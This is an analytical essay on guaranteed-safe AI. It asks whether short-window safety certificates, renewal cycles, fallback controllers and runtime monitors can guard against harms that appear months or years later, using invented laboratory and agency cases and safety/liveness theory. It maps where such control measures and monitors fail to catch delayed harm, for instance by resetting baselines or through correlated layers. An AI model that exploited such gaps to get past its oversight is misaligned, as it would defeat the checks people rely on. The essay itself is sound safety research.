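# Whether Guaranteed-Safe AI Can Rely on Short-Horizon Guarantees for Long-Horizon Harms

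## Guaranteed-safe AI and harms that take years

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for controlling powerful AI systems. The AI may act on the world only after a separate component has shown, by a proof or a sound bound on probability, that the action meets a written safety standard. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced and defined the family. It argues that AI should be held to the standards of aircraft and nuclear plants, where a developer has to make the case for safety before anyone relies on the design. AI developers mostly rely on testing instead. They look for bad behaviour, fix what they find and release the system. This can reveal failures but cannot show that none remain. Testers examined ChatGPT for several months, but users got round its precautions within a day of its release.

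A proof would be better, if anyone can get one. But it is much easier to prove something about what an AI system will do to a power grid over the next hour than over the next three years. Some of the gravest harms people fear from AI take months or years to appear, such as a contribution to a pandemic or the slow weakening of a public institution. These are *delayed harms*, meaning that they appear after the period covered by the safety check that approved their cause.

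### World model, safety specification, verifier

The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs change the world. Given a state of the world and an action, it returns what may happen next. Formally, it returns a set of probability distributions, so modellers don't have to assign probabilities where nobody can. Engineers can write such a model by hand for an aircraft controller. For messier settings, Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to write much of it, ideally with human experts auditing the result. The model only needs to cover what is relevant to the safety question.

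The *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), gives an example that comes to this:

P(someone comes to harm with the AI acting, and would not have with the AI doing nothing) < 10⁻⁴

Harm that would have happened anyway does not count. This is sensible, but applying it takes more work over longer periods, because someone has to model what would happen both with and without the AI, as far ahead as the harm might occur.

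The *verifier* computes or bounds that probability and, if the number is low enough, issues a *certificate*, which is evidence that others can check. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so an untrusted AI can search for a proof and a program of a few hundred lines can check it. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, with a proof short enough for people to read. They ask for level 8 or above, and red-teaming and the usual test suites fall well below that.

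Certificates carry dates. In Dalrymple's general form, a certificate establishes that if condition A holds at time t₀, then the probability that condition B holds at time t₁ lies between two known numbers:

P(B at t₁ | A at t₀) ∈ [l, u]

The period from t₀ to t₁ is the *verification window*. The certificate gives no information about what happens after t₁ unless whoever wrote B chose it to constrain later events.

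The definition of guaranteed safe AI has no time cut-off. It requires the world model to cover all potential future effects that bear on the specification, conservatively where feasible. A one-week certificate can legitimately meet this requirement if nothing that matters happens after the week. It can also meet it if the specification covers only that week, which makes the proof easy but ignores an outbreak in month eight.

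### Guarantees relative to a model

Every guarantee of this kind holds only relative to the model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that formal verification provides "a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions", and that the methods available at the time could not give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave.

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) gives a good example of how much a proof's assumptions can leave out. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to guarantee that bugs in the lander's own software would not make it fail. This did not prove that the landing would succeed, because a defective transistor could have wrecked the mission without invalidating any of the theorems.

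Dalrymple and colleagues accept that their guarantees are only as good as the world model. They reply that any strategy for safe AI rests on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least lets an auditor challenge those beliefs. This seems right as a reason to have a model, but it does not make the model accurate in year three.

It does help to use a *sound over-approximation*, a cautious model that may allow more behaviours than the real system has but omits none of them. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) gives the example of a model that specifies only that a temperature is below 50, not its exact value. If a tank is really at 41 degrees, such a model includes the true temperature along with others that the tank doesn't have.

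- If the specification forbids anything above 60, the loose bound is good enough and the verifier can issue a certificate.
- If the specification forbids anything above 45, the tank is still safe, but the verifier cannot show it, and the operators lose a harmless action.
- If the model had put the temperature below 40, it would have been tighter and false, and any proof resting on it would be worthless.

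So with a sound model, the verifier may reject some safe actions but will not approve a dangerous one. The same approach extends to people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate. They would instead have the model include a set of ways a person might behave, without assigning probabilities to them, and require the verifier to check the specification against each one. A proof inside the model cannot establish whether the set is complete, because that depends on how people actually behave.

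### Why predictions loosen with time

Suppose the tank in the earlier example has a heater and starts at 20 degrees. The model specifies only that the heater adds at most 2 degrees an hour, so the upper bound on the temperature is 22 degrees after one hour, 40 after ten and 60 after twenty. After the twentieth hour, the verifier can no longer rule out a breach of the 60-degree limit, even if a thermostat has long kept the real tank at 37. The model is still sound, but its bound is too loose to show that the tank is safe.

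If the model includes the thermostat, the bound stops growing. Bounds therefore need not loosen over time, but they do when the model omits whatever keeps the real system stable. Engineers can make credible claims about the safety of bridges over decades. According to figures that Dalrymple and colleagues cite, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought failures below 0.4% per decade. Bridge builders know their loads and materials. Dalrymple wants the same for early applications of guaranteed safe AI, which should be "known in principle" and "predictable in principle", the second meaning that small initial differences do not overwhelm the forecast.

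Outside such domains, small errors in the world model add up. Dalrymple and colleagues show in a footnote that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy (the rule by which the AI chooses its actions) proved safe for n steps is safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε were one in a thousand per day, for example, this lower bound would be 99.3% after a week, 97% after a month, 69% after a year and 33% after three years. The true probability may be far higher, but the argument supports only the lower bound. Keeping the bound at 99% for three years would require a daily ε of about one in 109,000 and grounds for believing that the error rate is that low.

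Human behavior makes long-horizon guarantees harder. If a person has three options a day, there are 2,187 possible sequences of choices in a week and about 206 trillion in a 30-day month. A clever verifier need not check each sequence separately, but it must bound the harm from the worst one, and over a long enough period the worst thing a person might do is very bad. Ammann concedes that guaranteed safe AI is a poor fit for problems where the outcome depends on what particular individuals do and no law of large numbers averages out their behavior. In Ammann's view, it is best suited to domains that are not dominated by chaotic dynamics.

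Conditions also change, partly because of the AI itself. A million miles without an intervention is evidence of a self-driving car's safety only while other drivers keep behaving as they did during those miles. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they get used to them. They advise assuming that such shifts will occur, since using powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations.

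One response is to keep updating the model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that refine a predictive model as they act and build from it a symbolic abstraction that a verifier can use. It cites research on world models with measurable error, and aims for agents to detect and correct their departures from the specification. This should help with drift that shows up in the data. But the model's error on this year's data does not bound its error on next year's, and if a harm takes three years to appear, the observation that would correct the model may be the harm itself.

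### The laboratory case and the agency case

Two invented cases bring out different parts of the difficulty.

In the *laboratory case*, an AI system runs the daily work of a biological laboratory. It schedules experiments, orders supplies and approves each step before staff or machines carry it out. It approves a step that meets every rule in the specification. That step contributes to an outbreak eight months later, through several decisions that other people make in between. The verification window is one week, and the certificate is correct for that week.

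In the *agency case*, an AI system advises a public agency that decides on permits. Officials sign every decision and may overrule the advice, but over time they check less of it. The officials who could do the work unaided retire, and their successors have never done it. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the second thesis of the ARIA programme, raises a similar worry that institutions may be unable to absorb the technology without losing the channels through which people keep them aligned with human interests.

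| | Laboratory case | Agency case |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | The request, the approval and a valid certificate; all instruments within limits | Officials check each recommendation and overrule some |
| Month 1 | The result of the step and the laboratory's records; nobody is ill | Decisions come faster and overrulings are rarer, which fits good advice and careless checking equally well |
| Year 3 | The outbreak is more than two years old; investigators may or may not have traced it to the step | Nobody on the staff can do the work unaided, which may come to light only when the advice fails or the system is down |

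In the laboratory case, one approval mattered, and a good enough model might have caught it on day 1. A central disagreement between critics and defenders is how good that model would need to be. Dickson argues that precisely predicting what a new virus does to people would require simulating the virus and a whole human body over years. The leading simulation in 2022 covered a single minimal cell for 20 minutes of simulated time.

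Ammann replies to critics that a guarantee does not need that precision. To show that a virus will not infect people, it would be enough to show that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell, though this test would also rule out some helpful gene therapies. No one has such a test working at scale, and Ammann admits that the wider scheme around it is too hard for present capabilities. Still, over-approximation is most useful in cases like this, where it replaces a forecast with a property that someone could check today. But the test covers only the material, not people's later decisions, such as what a colleague decides in month five after reading the results.

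A model of the outbreak itself would not fill that gap either. Ammann's 2026 thesis suggests that in fields such as epidemiology the target of verification may have to shift "from correctness to consistency". A consistent epidemic model could greatly help a health ministry, but it could not support a certificate that no epidemic will follow.

In the agency case, each recommendation is harmless, so a verifier that checked them one at a time would be right to pass them all. The specification is also harder to write, because Dalrymple's formula requires a person who comes to harm, and the first loss here is an ability that the agency used to have. Applicants may not be harmed until years later, when the advice has gone wrong and nobody is left who can tell.

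### The question

Suppose every certificate is correct about its own window of a few days, and the operators add other safeguards. They might require each window to end in a safe condition, forbid irreversible actions, set limits on early warning signs, monitor the system as it runs, and rely on society to respond if the other safeguards miss something. Can the certificates and safeguards together justify a claim about harm over several years? For the laboratory, the claim might be that there is less than a one in ten thousand chance that anything the system approves this year will contribute to an outbreak within three years.

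Short certificates could make an outbreak less likely without justifying that number. Ammann and Dickson disagree sharply about short windows, but Ammann claims that guaranteed safe AI would still be useful with them, and a useful method may still not provide a three-year guarantee.

One possible answer is that there is some general way to combine short-horizon certificates and safeguards into a guarantee that lasts for years, whatever the harm. A second is that this works only under stated conditions, for instance that the cause leaves a visible trace while there is still time to act, and that somebody will act. Those conditions would need evidence of their own, and the guarantee would be no stronger than that evidence. A third is that guaranteed-safe AI cannot cover such harms, however many certificates are added, because they come about through people and institutions that nobody can soundly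 model.

Short-horizon monitoring may work for some long-horizon harms and not others. A dangerous step in a laboratory might leave a trace that a monitor can detect in the second week. But if an agency's officials stop reading the advice they receive, its paperwork can look the same for a long time as it would if they had read the advice and agreed with it.

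## Verifying one window at a time

The simplest way to manage with short certificates is to issue them in succession, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest. Operators could approve an AI system for a fixed period rather than indefinitely. If the verifier hasn't approved the next period by the time the current one ends, they would shut the system down or put it into a *safe mode*, a restricted form of operation that they already trust. Dalrymple and colleagues expect shorter periods to make verification easier and the guarantees more reliable.

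### The renewal cycle

In the laboratory case, with a window of one week, the cycle would go roughly like this:

1. On Monday the operators measure the state of the laboratory (stocks, running experiments, instrument readings) and enter it into the world model.
2. The AI system proposes a policy for the coming week.
3. The verifier tries to show that, starting from the measured state, the chance of violating the specification before next Monday is below the permitted limit.
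4. If it succeeds, it issues a certificate and the AI system runs the laboratory for the week.
5. Meanwhile a monitor compares what happens with what the model predicted.
6. Before the certificate expires, the operators start again at step 1. If the verifier cannot issue a new certificate in time, the laboratory goes into safe mode.

The system stops by default, whether the verifier finds a danger or runs out of computing time. This is cautious, but it makes the length of the window hard to choose. Ammann writes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a shorter window is easier to verify but leaves less time to verify the next one. She expects the right balance to vary by use.

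Safe mode needs design too. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody should disable a self-driving car's controller while the car is moving, so they want a trustworthy backup system that can bring the car to a safe state. Engineers already build such systems. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the *simplex architecture*, in which a high-performance but not fully verified controller runs the system until a monitor detects an imminent violation and a switch hands control to a backup. In a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground, the backup is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre. It can do very little else, which makes it easier to trust. In a 2024 thesis, Dalrymple planned a similar trade-off for AI, with a backup policy that performs worse at the task but has stronger guarantees in a wider range of situations.

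### What renewal repairs

The heater in the earlier tank example adds at most 2 degrees an hour. After twenty hours, the verifier could no longer rule out a breach of the 60-degree limit, although the tank was actually at 37 degrees.

If the operators read the thermometer every five hours, each reading replaces the accumulated bound with a measured temperature. From 37 degrees the tank can reach at most 47 in five hours, so the verifier renews the certificate, and it can keep doing so while readings stay at 50 or below. At 51 the bound becomes 61, so the verifier refuses and the operators switch off the heater, with the tank still 9 degrees under its limit. Renewal solves the problem of old observations and growing prediction error. The operators can also use the regular readings to discover that the model is wrong, for instance if the tank warms by 3 degrees in an hour.

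All this works because the thermometer measures the danger itself, the danger approaches gradually, and switching off the heater stops it.

Suppose instead that a seal starts to decay if the tank ever passes 45 degrees, and then fails 300 hours later whatever anyone does. The verifier checks only the 60-degree limit over the next five hours, so it lets the tank reach 46. Sixty more windows pass, each with a correct certificate, and then the seal fails. Reading the thermometer every minute would not have helped, because fresh readings shorten the time over which the verifier has to extrapolate from old data but not the 300-hour lag between cause and harm.

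An engineer who knew about the seal would just forbid 45 degrees. The hard cases are those where nobody knows which number to forbid.

### The bound over a day, a year and ten years

Dalrymple and colleagues' bound, (1 − ε)ⁿ, shows how quickly a guarantee can weaken. If ε is 0.0001 per hour, the chance of an event the model does not allow is at most 1 in 10,000 each hour.

| Period covered by the specification | Hours (n) | Lower bound on the probability of safety |
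|---|---|---|
| One day | 24 | 0.998 |
| One week | 168 | 0.983 |
| Eight months | 5,840 | 0.56 |
| One year | 8,760 | 0.42 |
| Ten years | 87,600 | 0.0002 |

The last row gives only a lower bound on the probability of safety, so the system's actual chance of causing harm could be much lower than 99.98%. Many model errors are harmless, and errors may cluster. Suppose there is one chance in 10,000 that the model is wrong from the first hour, and that otherwise it stays right forever. This fits the assumption about ε, and the system is then safe for ten years with probability at least 0.9999. The formula still gives 0.0002 because it covers the worst pattern of errors that ε permits. The ten-year bound is therefore compatible with both near-certain safety and near-certain failure.

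The formula also needs ε to hold in each hour *given that the model has been right so far*. If the modellers can justify ε only for each hour taken separately, the floor falls to 1 − nε, which is 0.12 after a year and zero after 10,000 hours (about fourteen months).

If the year is divided into weeks, each weekly certificate has a floor of 0.983, but multiplying 52 of them together gives 0.42 again because they cover the same hours. Weekly renewal improves the yearly figure only if it makes the model wrong less often. If the weekly measurements reduce ε tenfold, to 0.00001 per hour, the floor for a year rises to 0.92, and it takes ten years instead of one to fall to 0.42.

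Here n is the number of hours the *specification* covers, which may be longer than the AI system runs. If the AI runs the laboratory for one week and someone wants assurance about an outbreak eight months later, n is about 5,840 and the floor is 0.56. To show that a year's approvals carry less than a one in ten thousand chance of contributing to an outbreak within three years, this method would need an ε of about one in 263 million per hour, even if the proof inside the model were perfect.

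### The delayed-harm objection

The objection to relying on renewal has four premises.

1. An action can meet the specification throughout its own window and still start a process that causes harm later.
2. The windows that follow can be safe as well. The AI need not do anything else wrong, because other people or natural processes carry things forward.
3. Eventually a window comes up that includes the harm. The verifier cannot certify it, and the system goes into safe mode.
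4. Safe mode restricts what the AI does next. It does not reverse what the AI did months earlier, and by then the *point of no return*, after which no available response prevents the harm, may have passed.

If all four hold, every certificate was true, the operators followed the procedure, and the harm still occurs.

Suppose the outbreak comes on day 240, and after day 10 nobody can take back what the laboratory's step released, whether a sample or a result that others have read. The verifier looks seven days ahead, and the operators renew the certificate every day. The outbreak first falls inside a window on day 233, which is 223 days too late. To refuse a certificate by day 10, the verifier would have had to look 230 days ahead. The required look-ahead is at least the time between the point of no return and the harm, plus the time the response takes. That is a few seconds for an aircraft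 heading towards the ground, because pulling up works until shortly before impact, but for this outbreak it is nearly the whole delay between the laboratory's step and the harm.

This problem can arise even if the world model is correct. The model might contain the entire chain from the laboratory step to the outbreak, with accurate probabilities, but if the specification covers only this week, the verifier never uses the part of the model that covers later events. Better data would therefore not resolve this objection, although it would resolve many other objections to world models.

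The third premise may be too favorable to the proposal. Dalrymple's example specification counts a harm only if it would not have happened with the AI doing nothing, and somebody has to decide when "doing nothing" begins. If the operators reset that starting point at each renewal, the outbreak no longer counts against the AI, because by the week it happens people will fall ill whether or not the AI acts that week. The verifier then issues the certificate, and the laboratory does not even go into safe mode. Fixing the starting point at the date of first deployment avoids this, but then the modellers have to keep describing a world in which the AI never ran, and each month that world is further from anything they can observe.

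Resetting the baseline causes a similar problem in the agency case. Suppose the specification allows the officials' ability to work unaided to fall by at most 1% a week, and each Monday's measurement becomes the new starting point. The agency can stay within the limit every week and have 59% of the original ability left after a year, and 21% after three. If a certificate then fails, safe mode shuts down the AI system and triggers the harm, because the permits are left to officials who can no longer handle them.

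Defenders can still challenge the premises by forbidding early signs of trouble, insisting that actions be reversible, or requiring each window to end in what control engineers call a terminal invariant set, a set of acceptable states in which a known policy can keep the system forever. Each of these additions to the renewal cycle needs its own evidence. The cycle alone doesn't address the objection, which is stronger if the AI system optimises only for results inside the window.

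### Dickson and Ammann on short horizons

Dickson thinks we can get guarantees over short periods at best, and that even these will concern rough approximations of how a system behaves in the physical world. Ammann treats the achievable horizon as an open question, but she writes that even if Dickson is right about the horizon, short ones "would not be particularly detrimental to the usefulness" of guaranteed safe AI.

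Her main argument is that the verifier only has to show that a powerful controller keeps the system in a *recoverable state*, from which a more conservative baseline controller could still return it to a safe course. The verifier does not have to show that the powerful controller is safe far into the future. It looks at least two steps ahead. If two more steps under the powerful controller would make the system unrecoverable, the baseline controller takes over at the next step, while it can still succeed. The design she has in mind comes from Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), who proved in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can replace an advance proof that the baseline controller is safe. This matters because many good controllers, including neural networks, are hard to verify in advance. In one of their two case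 studies, neural networks provably prevented collisions within groups of F-16 aircraft, even though the controllers sometimes issued unsafe commands.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a short window is useless, but it does not remove the long horizon, because someone still has to work out which states are recoverable. For the aircraft, an engineer can calculate whether a manoeuvre will keep them apart. For the laboratory, a state on day 2 is recoverable if some available policy could still prevent the outbreak. To know that, the verifier needs a model of the next eight months, including what people will do. It is also hard to say what the baseline controller would be, because a cautious program can stop ordering supplies but cannot make a colleague forget a result.

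So the argument works where a trusted fallback exists and engineers can calculate when it will still succeed. Ammann excludes chaotic domains and also asks for a solid scientific understanding. She names electrical grids, supply chains and R&D processes as good fits. Grids probably suit short windows best, since overloads and blackouts tend to follow their causes quickly. R&D processes are a stranger choice. The laboratory in the running example is one, and people may understand its scheduling and chemistry very well but have little idea what its results will lead to.

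The limit might be better set by type of harm than by domain. A weekly certificate could reasonably cover fires and chemical spills in that laboratory, because their causes act within hours and shutting down usually helps. The same certificate would give very little assurance against an outbreak, unless something like DNA screening could stop the dangerous material at the start. Ammann and Dickson also disagree about DNA screening.

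Evidence on this may be slow to arrive. ARIA has dropped a planned second round of funding for applications in which software controls physical processes, and has moved its demonstrations to cybersecurity, where it is spending £22 million on eight projects. These projects should show whether AI can help produce proofs for real software and hardware, but they are unlikely to reveal much about harms that take eight months and pass through several people's decisions.

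### Monitoring alongside a guarantee

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used library for testing software, argued in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only moves the problem, since someone must still show that the model matches reality. He would rather researchers spent the time on threat modelling, asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or would not. In a comment under Ammann's post, he called runtime monitoring an excellent idea but said it would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee".

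Taken literally this is wrong, because the guarantee is conditional on the model and the monitor checks the model. The chance of harm within a window is at most the sum of two quantities:

- the chance that the system violates the specification although the model is right, which the verifier bounds
- the chance that the model is wrong and the monitor fails to catch the error in time

With the hourly ε used above, the model goes wrong in at most 1.7% of weeks. If a monitor catches nine in ten of those errors early enough for the backup to work, the second quantity falls to 0.17%. Dalrymple and colleagues call this defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection so that one can fail without disaster, and Ammann's 2026 thesis describes runtime monitoring the same way. Under its plan, the verifier would certify the main controller, the monitor and the backup controller together for some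 systems.

Hatfield-Dodds's objection to the word "guaranteed" is more convincing. Most people hear it as a promise about the world, and such a promise would not need a monitor. Another commenter, who works on guaranteed safe AI, sees it as a source of imperfect "swiss cheese" layers of safety, and thought the name was a misnomer if others saw it that way too.

Safety layers also help less when they tend to fail together. Dalrymple and colleagues give the standard rule that if two redundant components each fail at most once in n times, and the failures are independent, both fail together at most once in n² times. For delayed harm, a certificate and a monitor that rely on the same model are not independent. The dangerous step in the laboratory goes as planned and that week's data match the model's predictions, so the monitor has nothing to flag, possibly until people are ill. An independent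 layer would have to look for early signs of an outbreak rather than for errors in the model.

Hatfield-Dodds also complained that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the need for guarantees on current or near-future AI to argue that it is important. He concedes that these are often different people. The criticism seems fair for delayed harm, since short windows look workable for power grids but guarantees look most needed for pandemics. Threat modelling, his alternative, would help with part of this because it could start from an outbreak and work back to the laboratory steps that might contribute to it, which a weekly certificate does not do. It would not produce a probability.

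### Covering all future effects

Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover all relevant future effects. Whether a one-week window meets that requirement depends on what is limited to a week.

If only the *deployment* lasts a week, there is no conflict. The AI acts for seven days, and the verifier follows the consequences for as long as they might matter, say three years. With a good enough model, the dangerous laboratory step would then fail verification on day 1. The short deployment also saves work. If the AI has ten options a day, the verifier faces ten million possible sequences of AI decisions over a week, compared with a number more than a thousand digits long over three years. But most of the difficulty of long horizons remains, because the consequences still run for three years through other people's choices, and the floor from the earlier calculation is 0.07.

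If the verifier also stops following consequences after a week, the guarantee no longer meets the requirement for any specification meant to rule out outbreaks. Dalrymple and colleagues present shorter horizons as a way to make verification tractable, but they don't distinguish this arrangement from one in which the verifier keeps following consequences after the week ends. Stopping at a week provides most of the tractability, but it also allows delayed harm to go undetected.

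One of the possible applications they list shows this clearly. It is a "climate agent" that designs geoengineering schemes (deliberate, large-scale interventions in the climate) which verifiably stabilise the climate without compromising the health of the ecosystem. A weekly window would be close to useless here. Under almost any scheme, good or terrible, the climate will be about as stable after a week as it is today, so the verifier would pass nearly all of them. Keeping the floor at 99% over thirty years would require an ε of about one in 26 million per hour.

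Stopping might not be safe either. If a scheme works by reflecting sunlight and has to be kept going, shutting it down lets the suppressed warming return, possibly fast. Safe mode would have to be a plan for winding the scheme down over many years, and verification would have to cover all of those years.

A defender could reply that climate is easier to predict than weather. Physical limits on how much energy the planet gains and loses constrain its average temperature, so a sound over-approximation might bound that temperature for decades without forecasting individual storms. This argument is reasonable for temperature but much less convincing for the health of the ecosystem, which is in the same specification. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis still listed climate prediction among the areas to explore, partly to support people's decisions. Ammann's 2026 thesis puts climate and epidemiology under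 scientific modelling, where the goal is "not certified autonomy" but models that people can audit and use. That aim is much smaller than building a certified climate agent, and it is probably the right one for harms this slow.

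## What a finite record can show: safety and liveness properties

A week's record from the laboratory is too short to reveal an outbreak on day 240, but a 240-day record would reveal it. Computer scientists call a requirement a *safety property* if a long enough record would reveal any violation, and a *liveness property* if no record, however long, could reveal one. Avoiding a delayed harm is a safety property, though it's easy to mistake it for a liveness property.

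*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) distinguishes safety from liveness properties for programs in which several processes run at once. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. In one of the paper's examples, a producer puts messages into a buffer and a consumer takes them out. One safety property here is that the producer never puts a message into a full buffer. An example of a liveness property is that a program eventually finishes.

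Alpern and Schneider (1985) defined these ideas precisely in *Defining Liveness*. They treat a behaviour as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. A program that stops is treated as repeating its last state forever. Each state could describe one day at the laboratory.

- P is a safety property if every behaviour σ that violates P has some finite beginning, its first i states, such that every behaviour starting that way also violates P. In symbols, σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i ∀β: σ[..i]β ∉ P.
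- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning α has at least one continuation that satisfies P. In symbols, ∀α ∃β: αβ ∈ P.

A *bad prefix* is a finite beginning after which P is violated no matter what follows. P is a safety property if every violation of it starts with a bad prefix, and a liveness property if it has no bad prefixes. "Violated" is meant in a purely logical sense. For example, a tank that touches 61 degrees for a minute has permanently broken the rule "never above 60", even if it then cools down without damage.

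Dalrymple and colleagues note that they do not use "safety" in this strict sense. Their safety specifications can include any important requirement on an AI system, so a specification may be a safety property, a liveness property, a mixture of the two, or a requirement that no single behaviour can meet or break.

### Splitting a requirement in two

"The sample stays in the freezer until someone destroys it" is a mixture. It requires that the sample never leaves before then, which is a safety property, and that someone eventually destroys it, which is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of one safety property and one liveness property. The proof is short:

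1. Let Safe be the set of all behaviours that contain no bad prefix for P. This is a safety property, and it includes everything in P.
2. Let Live be the set of all behaviours that are either in P or outside Safe.
3. A behaviour in both sets must be in P, because everything that Live adds to P lies outside Safe. So P = Safe ∩ Live.
4. Live is a liveness property. If a finite record has a continuation that satisfies P, that continuation is in Live. If it has none, the record is a bad prefix, so all its continuations are outside Safe and therefore in Live.

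A finite record can therefore show a violation of only the Safe part. It can show that the sample left the freezer, but not that nobody will ever destroy it.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that, so long as there are at least two possible states, any property is the intersection of two *liveness* properties. This sounds like a curiosity, but it shows how a careless split can hide a violation. Consider these two requirements:

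- No outbreak ever occurs, or the corridor light eventually stays on forever.
- No outbreak ever occurs, or the corridor light eventually stays off forever.

The light can't do both, so the two properties together mean "no outbreak ever occurs". But each is a liveness property by itself, so two monitors that each checked one of them would report nothing even after an outbreak.

### Three specifications for the laboratory

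Suppose a dangerous sample leaves the laboratory on day 2. After day 10 nobody can undo the release, and the outbreak comes on day 240. The specification could have taken at least three forms.

"No outbreak ever occurs" is a safety property. The first 240 days are a bad prefix because they include an outbreak, and nothing that happens later can change that.

"The laboratory eventually contains every release" is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider call this form *leads-to*, meaning that whenever one kind of event happens, another kind eventually follows. A released sample that is still missing after ten years does not violate the property, because it is logically possible that the laboratory will recover it in year eleven.

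"The laboratory contains every release within 30 days" is a safety property, because the specification has failed if a sample is still missing 30 days after its release.

*Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (Henzinger, 1992) explains that a requirement to respond within a set time has many of the characteristics of a safety property, provided that time eventually passes the deadline. This condition can fail in mathematical models that allow infinitely many events before the deadline, but not in a model with one state per day.

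### What a deadline costs

With a deadline, 30 days of records can show that the requirement was violated, which no finite record could show without one. But if the sample has infected someone by day 10, recovering it on day 25 meets the specification and does nothing about the infection. An eight-day limit would be better for this sample, but a laboratory that took twelve days to recover something harmless would violate it. The right deadline depends on the organism and on how people move around, so choosing it relies on the world model as well.

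A monitor may also be unable to enforce a deadline. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* discusses a rule that no user may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property, but a mechanism that works by halting a program cannot enforce it, because time keeps passing after the program halts. Halting would work if the rule counted the program's steps instead of seconds. The laboratory's deadline is in days, so shutting down the AI system on day 31 would not keep day 32 from arriving.

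With weekly certificates, the day 32 deadline falls in the fifth window, so the verifier can correctly approve the first four while the sample is still missing. Before approving the fifth, it has to show that the laboratory will recover the sample in time. It can do this only if the operators have kept a record of the missing sample in the measured state from week to week. Restarting the 30-day clock every Monday would postpone the deadline indefinitely.

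### Long bad prefixes

"No outbreak ever occurs" has the same logical form as "the tank never exceeds 60 degrees". A finite record can show either violation, though the tank may exceed its limit within hours and the laboratory outbreak takes 240 days. Many delayed harms likewise violate ordinary safety properties, but the shortest bad prefix is longer than the verification window.

Splitting the requirement into weeks also doesn't change its meaning. The endless series of claims "no outbreak in week 1", "no outbreak in week 2" and so on is equivalent to "no outbreak ever occurs". But the claim that fails is the one for week 35, and weekly renewal reaches that claim too late to prevent the outbreak.

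Formal verification can cover unlimited time if the right kind of proof is available, so the fact that an outbreak is a long way off is not in itself a reason that verification can't handle it. *Recognizing safety and liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1987) connects safety properties to *invariance arguments*, in which the prover finds a condition that holds at the start and shows that every permitted step preserves it. In Lamport's buffer example, the condition implies that the number of messages stays between zero and the buffer's capacity, and checking each kind of step once establishes this for all time.

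Proving a liveness property requires a different argument, based on a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall forever. For instance, one might prove that a laboratory eventually recovers all its missing samples by showing that the number missing falls every week and that no new ones go missing.

The prover needs an invariant for the laboratory that already fails on day 2, such as "every dangerous sample is in sealed storage". "No outbreak so far" is too weak, because it is true on day 239 and the next step makes it false. If each permitted step preserves the stronger condition, and if outbreaks of the relevant kind can only start from a sample outside storage, the verifier only needs to check one step at a time.

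The second "if" contains the long-horizon claim. Biologists might defend it for a sample of a known pathogen. It would be much harder to defend for a laboratory result that a colleague reads and uses five months later, because nobody has identified a condition on results that is equivalent to sealed storage.

### Gradual loss in the agency

The definition of a safety property allows the bad thing to be almost anything, but Alpern and Schneider point out that it must be discrete, meaning that if it happens, there is an identifiable point at which it happens. An outbreak roughly meets this condition because health authorities can define one by a number of linked cases, but the agency's loss of ability has no such point.

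In the earlier example, the officials' ability to work unaided fell by 1% a week and stood at 59% after a year. The agency did not lose its competence in any particular week. A specification could define such a week by setting a minimum level of ability and requiring that officials be tested on a sample of permits without the AI system. For the same decline, a minimum of 70% of the original ability would be violated in week 36 and a minimum of 60% in week 51, so the date of the violation depends on the specification.

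A floor can still be useful even if, like a speed limit, it is arbitrary. "Ability never falls below 70%" is a safety property that a monitor can check, provided that someone runs the tests; signed permits alone would not supply the data. But a violation shows only that a measurement fell below a chosen threshold. Showing that serious harm lies below that threshold requires a separate argument.

Requirements about long-run averages are even harder to check against a finite record. Some researchers extend the theory to quantitative properties, which give each behaviour a score instead of a pass or fail. Mazzocchi (2023) lists minimal response time as an example of safety and average response time as an example of liveness. Likewise, three careless years cannot violate a requirement that officials check permits carefully *on average over the long run*, because enough careful years afterwards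 would bring the average back up. Setting a fixed floor for the average over the past twelve months would avoid this problem, but someone would again have to choose the period and the floor.

### What a monitor can decide

Schneider studied monitors that watch a system's steps and stop it when it is about to break a rule, and proved that they can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor can't see future steps, so it has to judge a run by what has happened so far, and it must reject any run it rejects after a finite time. In one of his examples, once a customer has paid, a monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except provide the service. It cannot make the seller provide the service, because the seller can stop acting altogether.

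As the deadline showed, a monitor cannot enforce every safety property. It has to control the step that would cause the violation. When the outbreak begins on day 240, the AI system may have been off for months, leaving the monitor no step to block.

The usual solution is to enforce something stricter. A monitor could block every unscreened shipment, which would rule out some outbreaks if the screening works. Schneider notes that enforcing a stricter policy always enforces the weaker one it implies, but may also forbid harmless runs, as happens in the extreme case of a policy that forbids everything.

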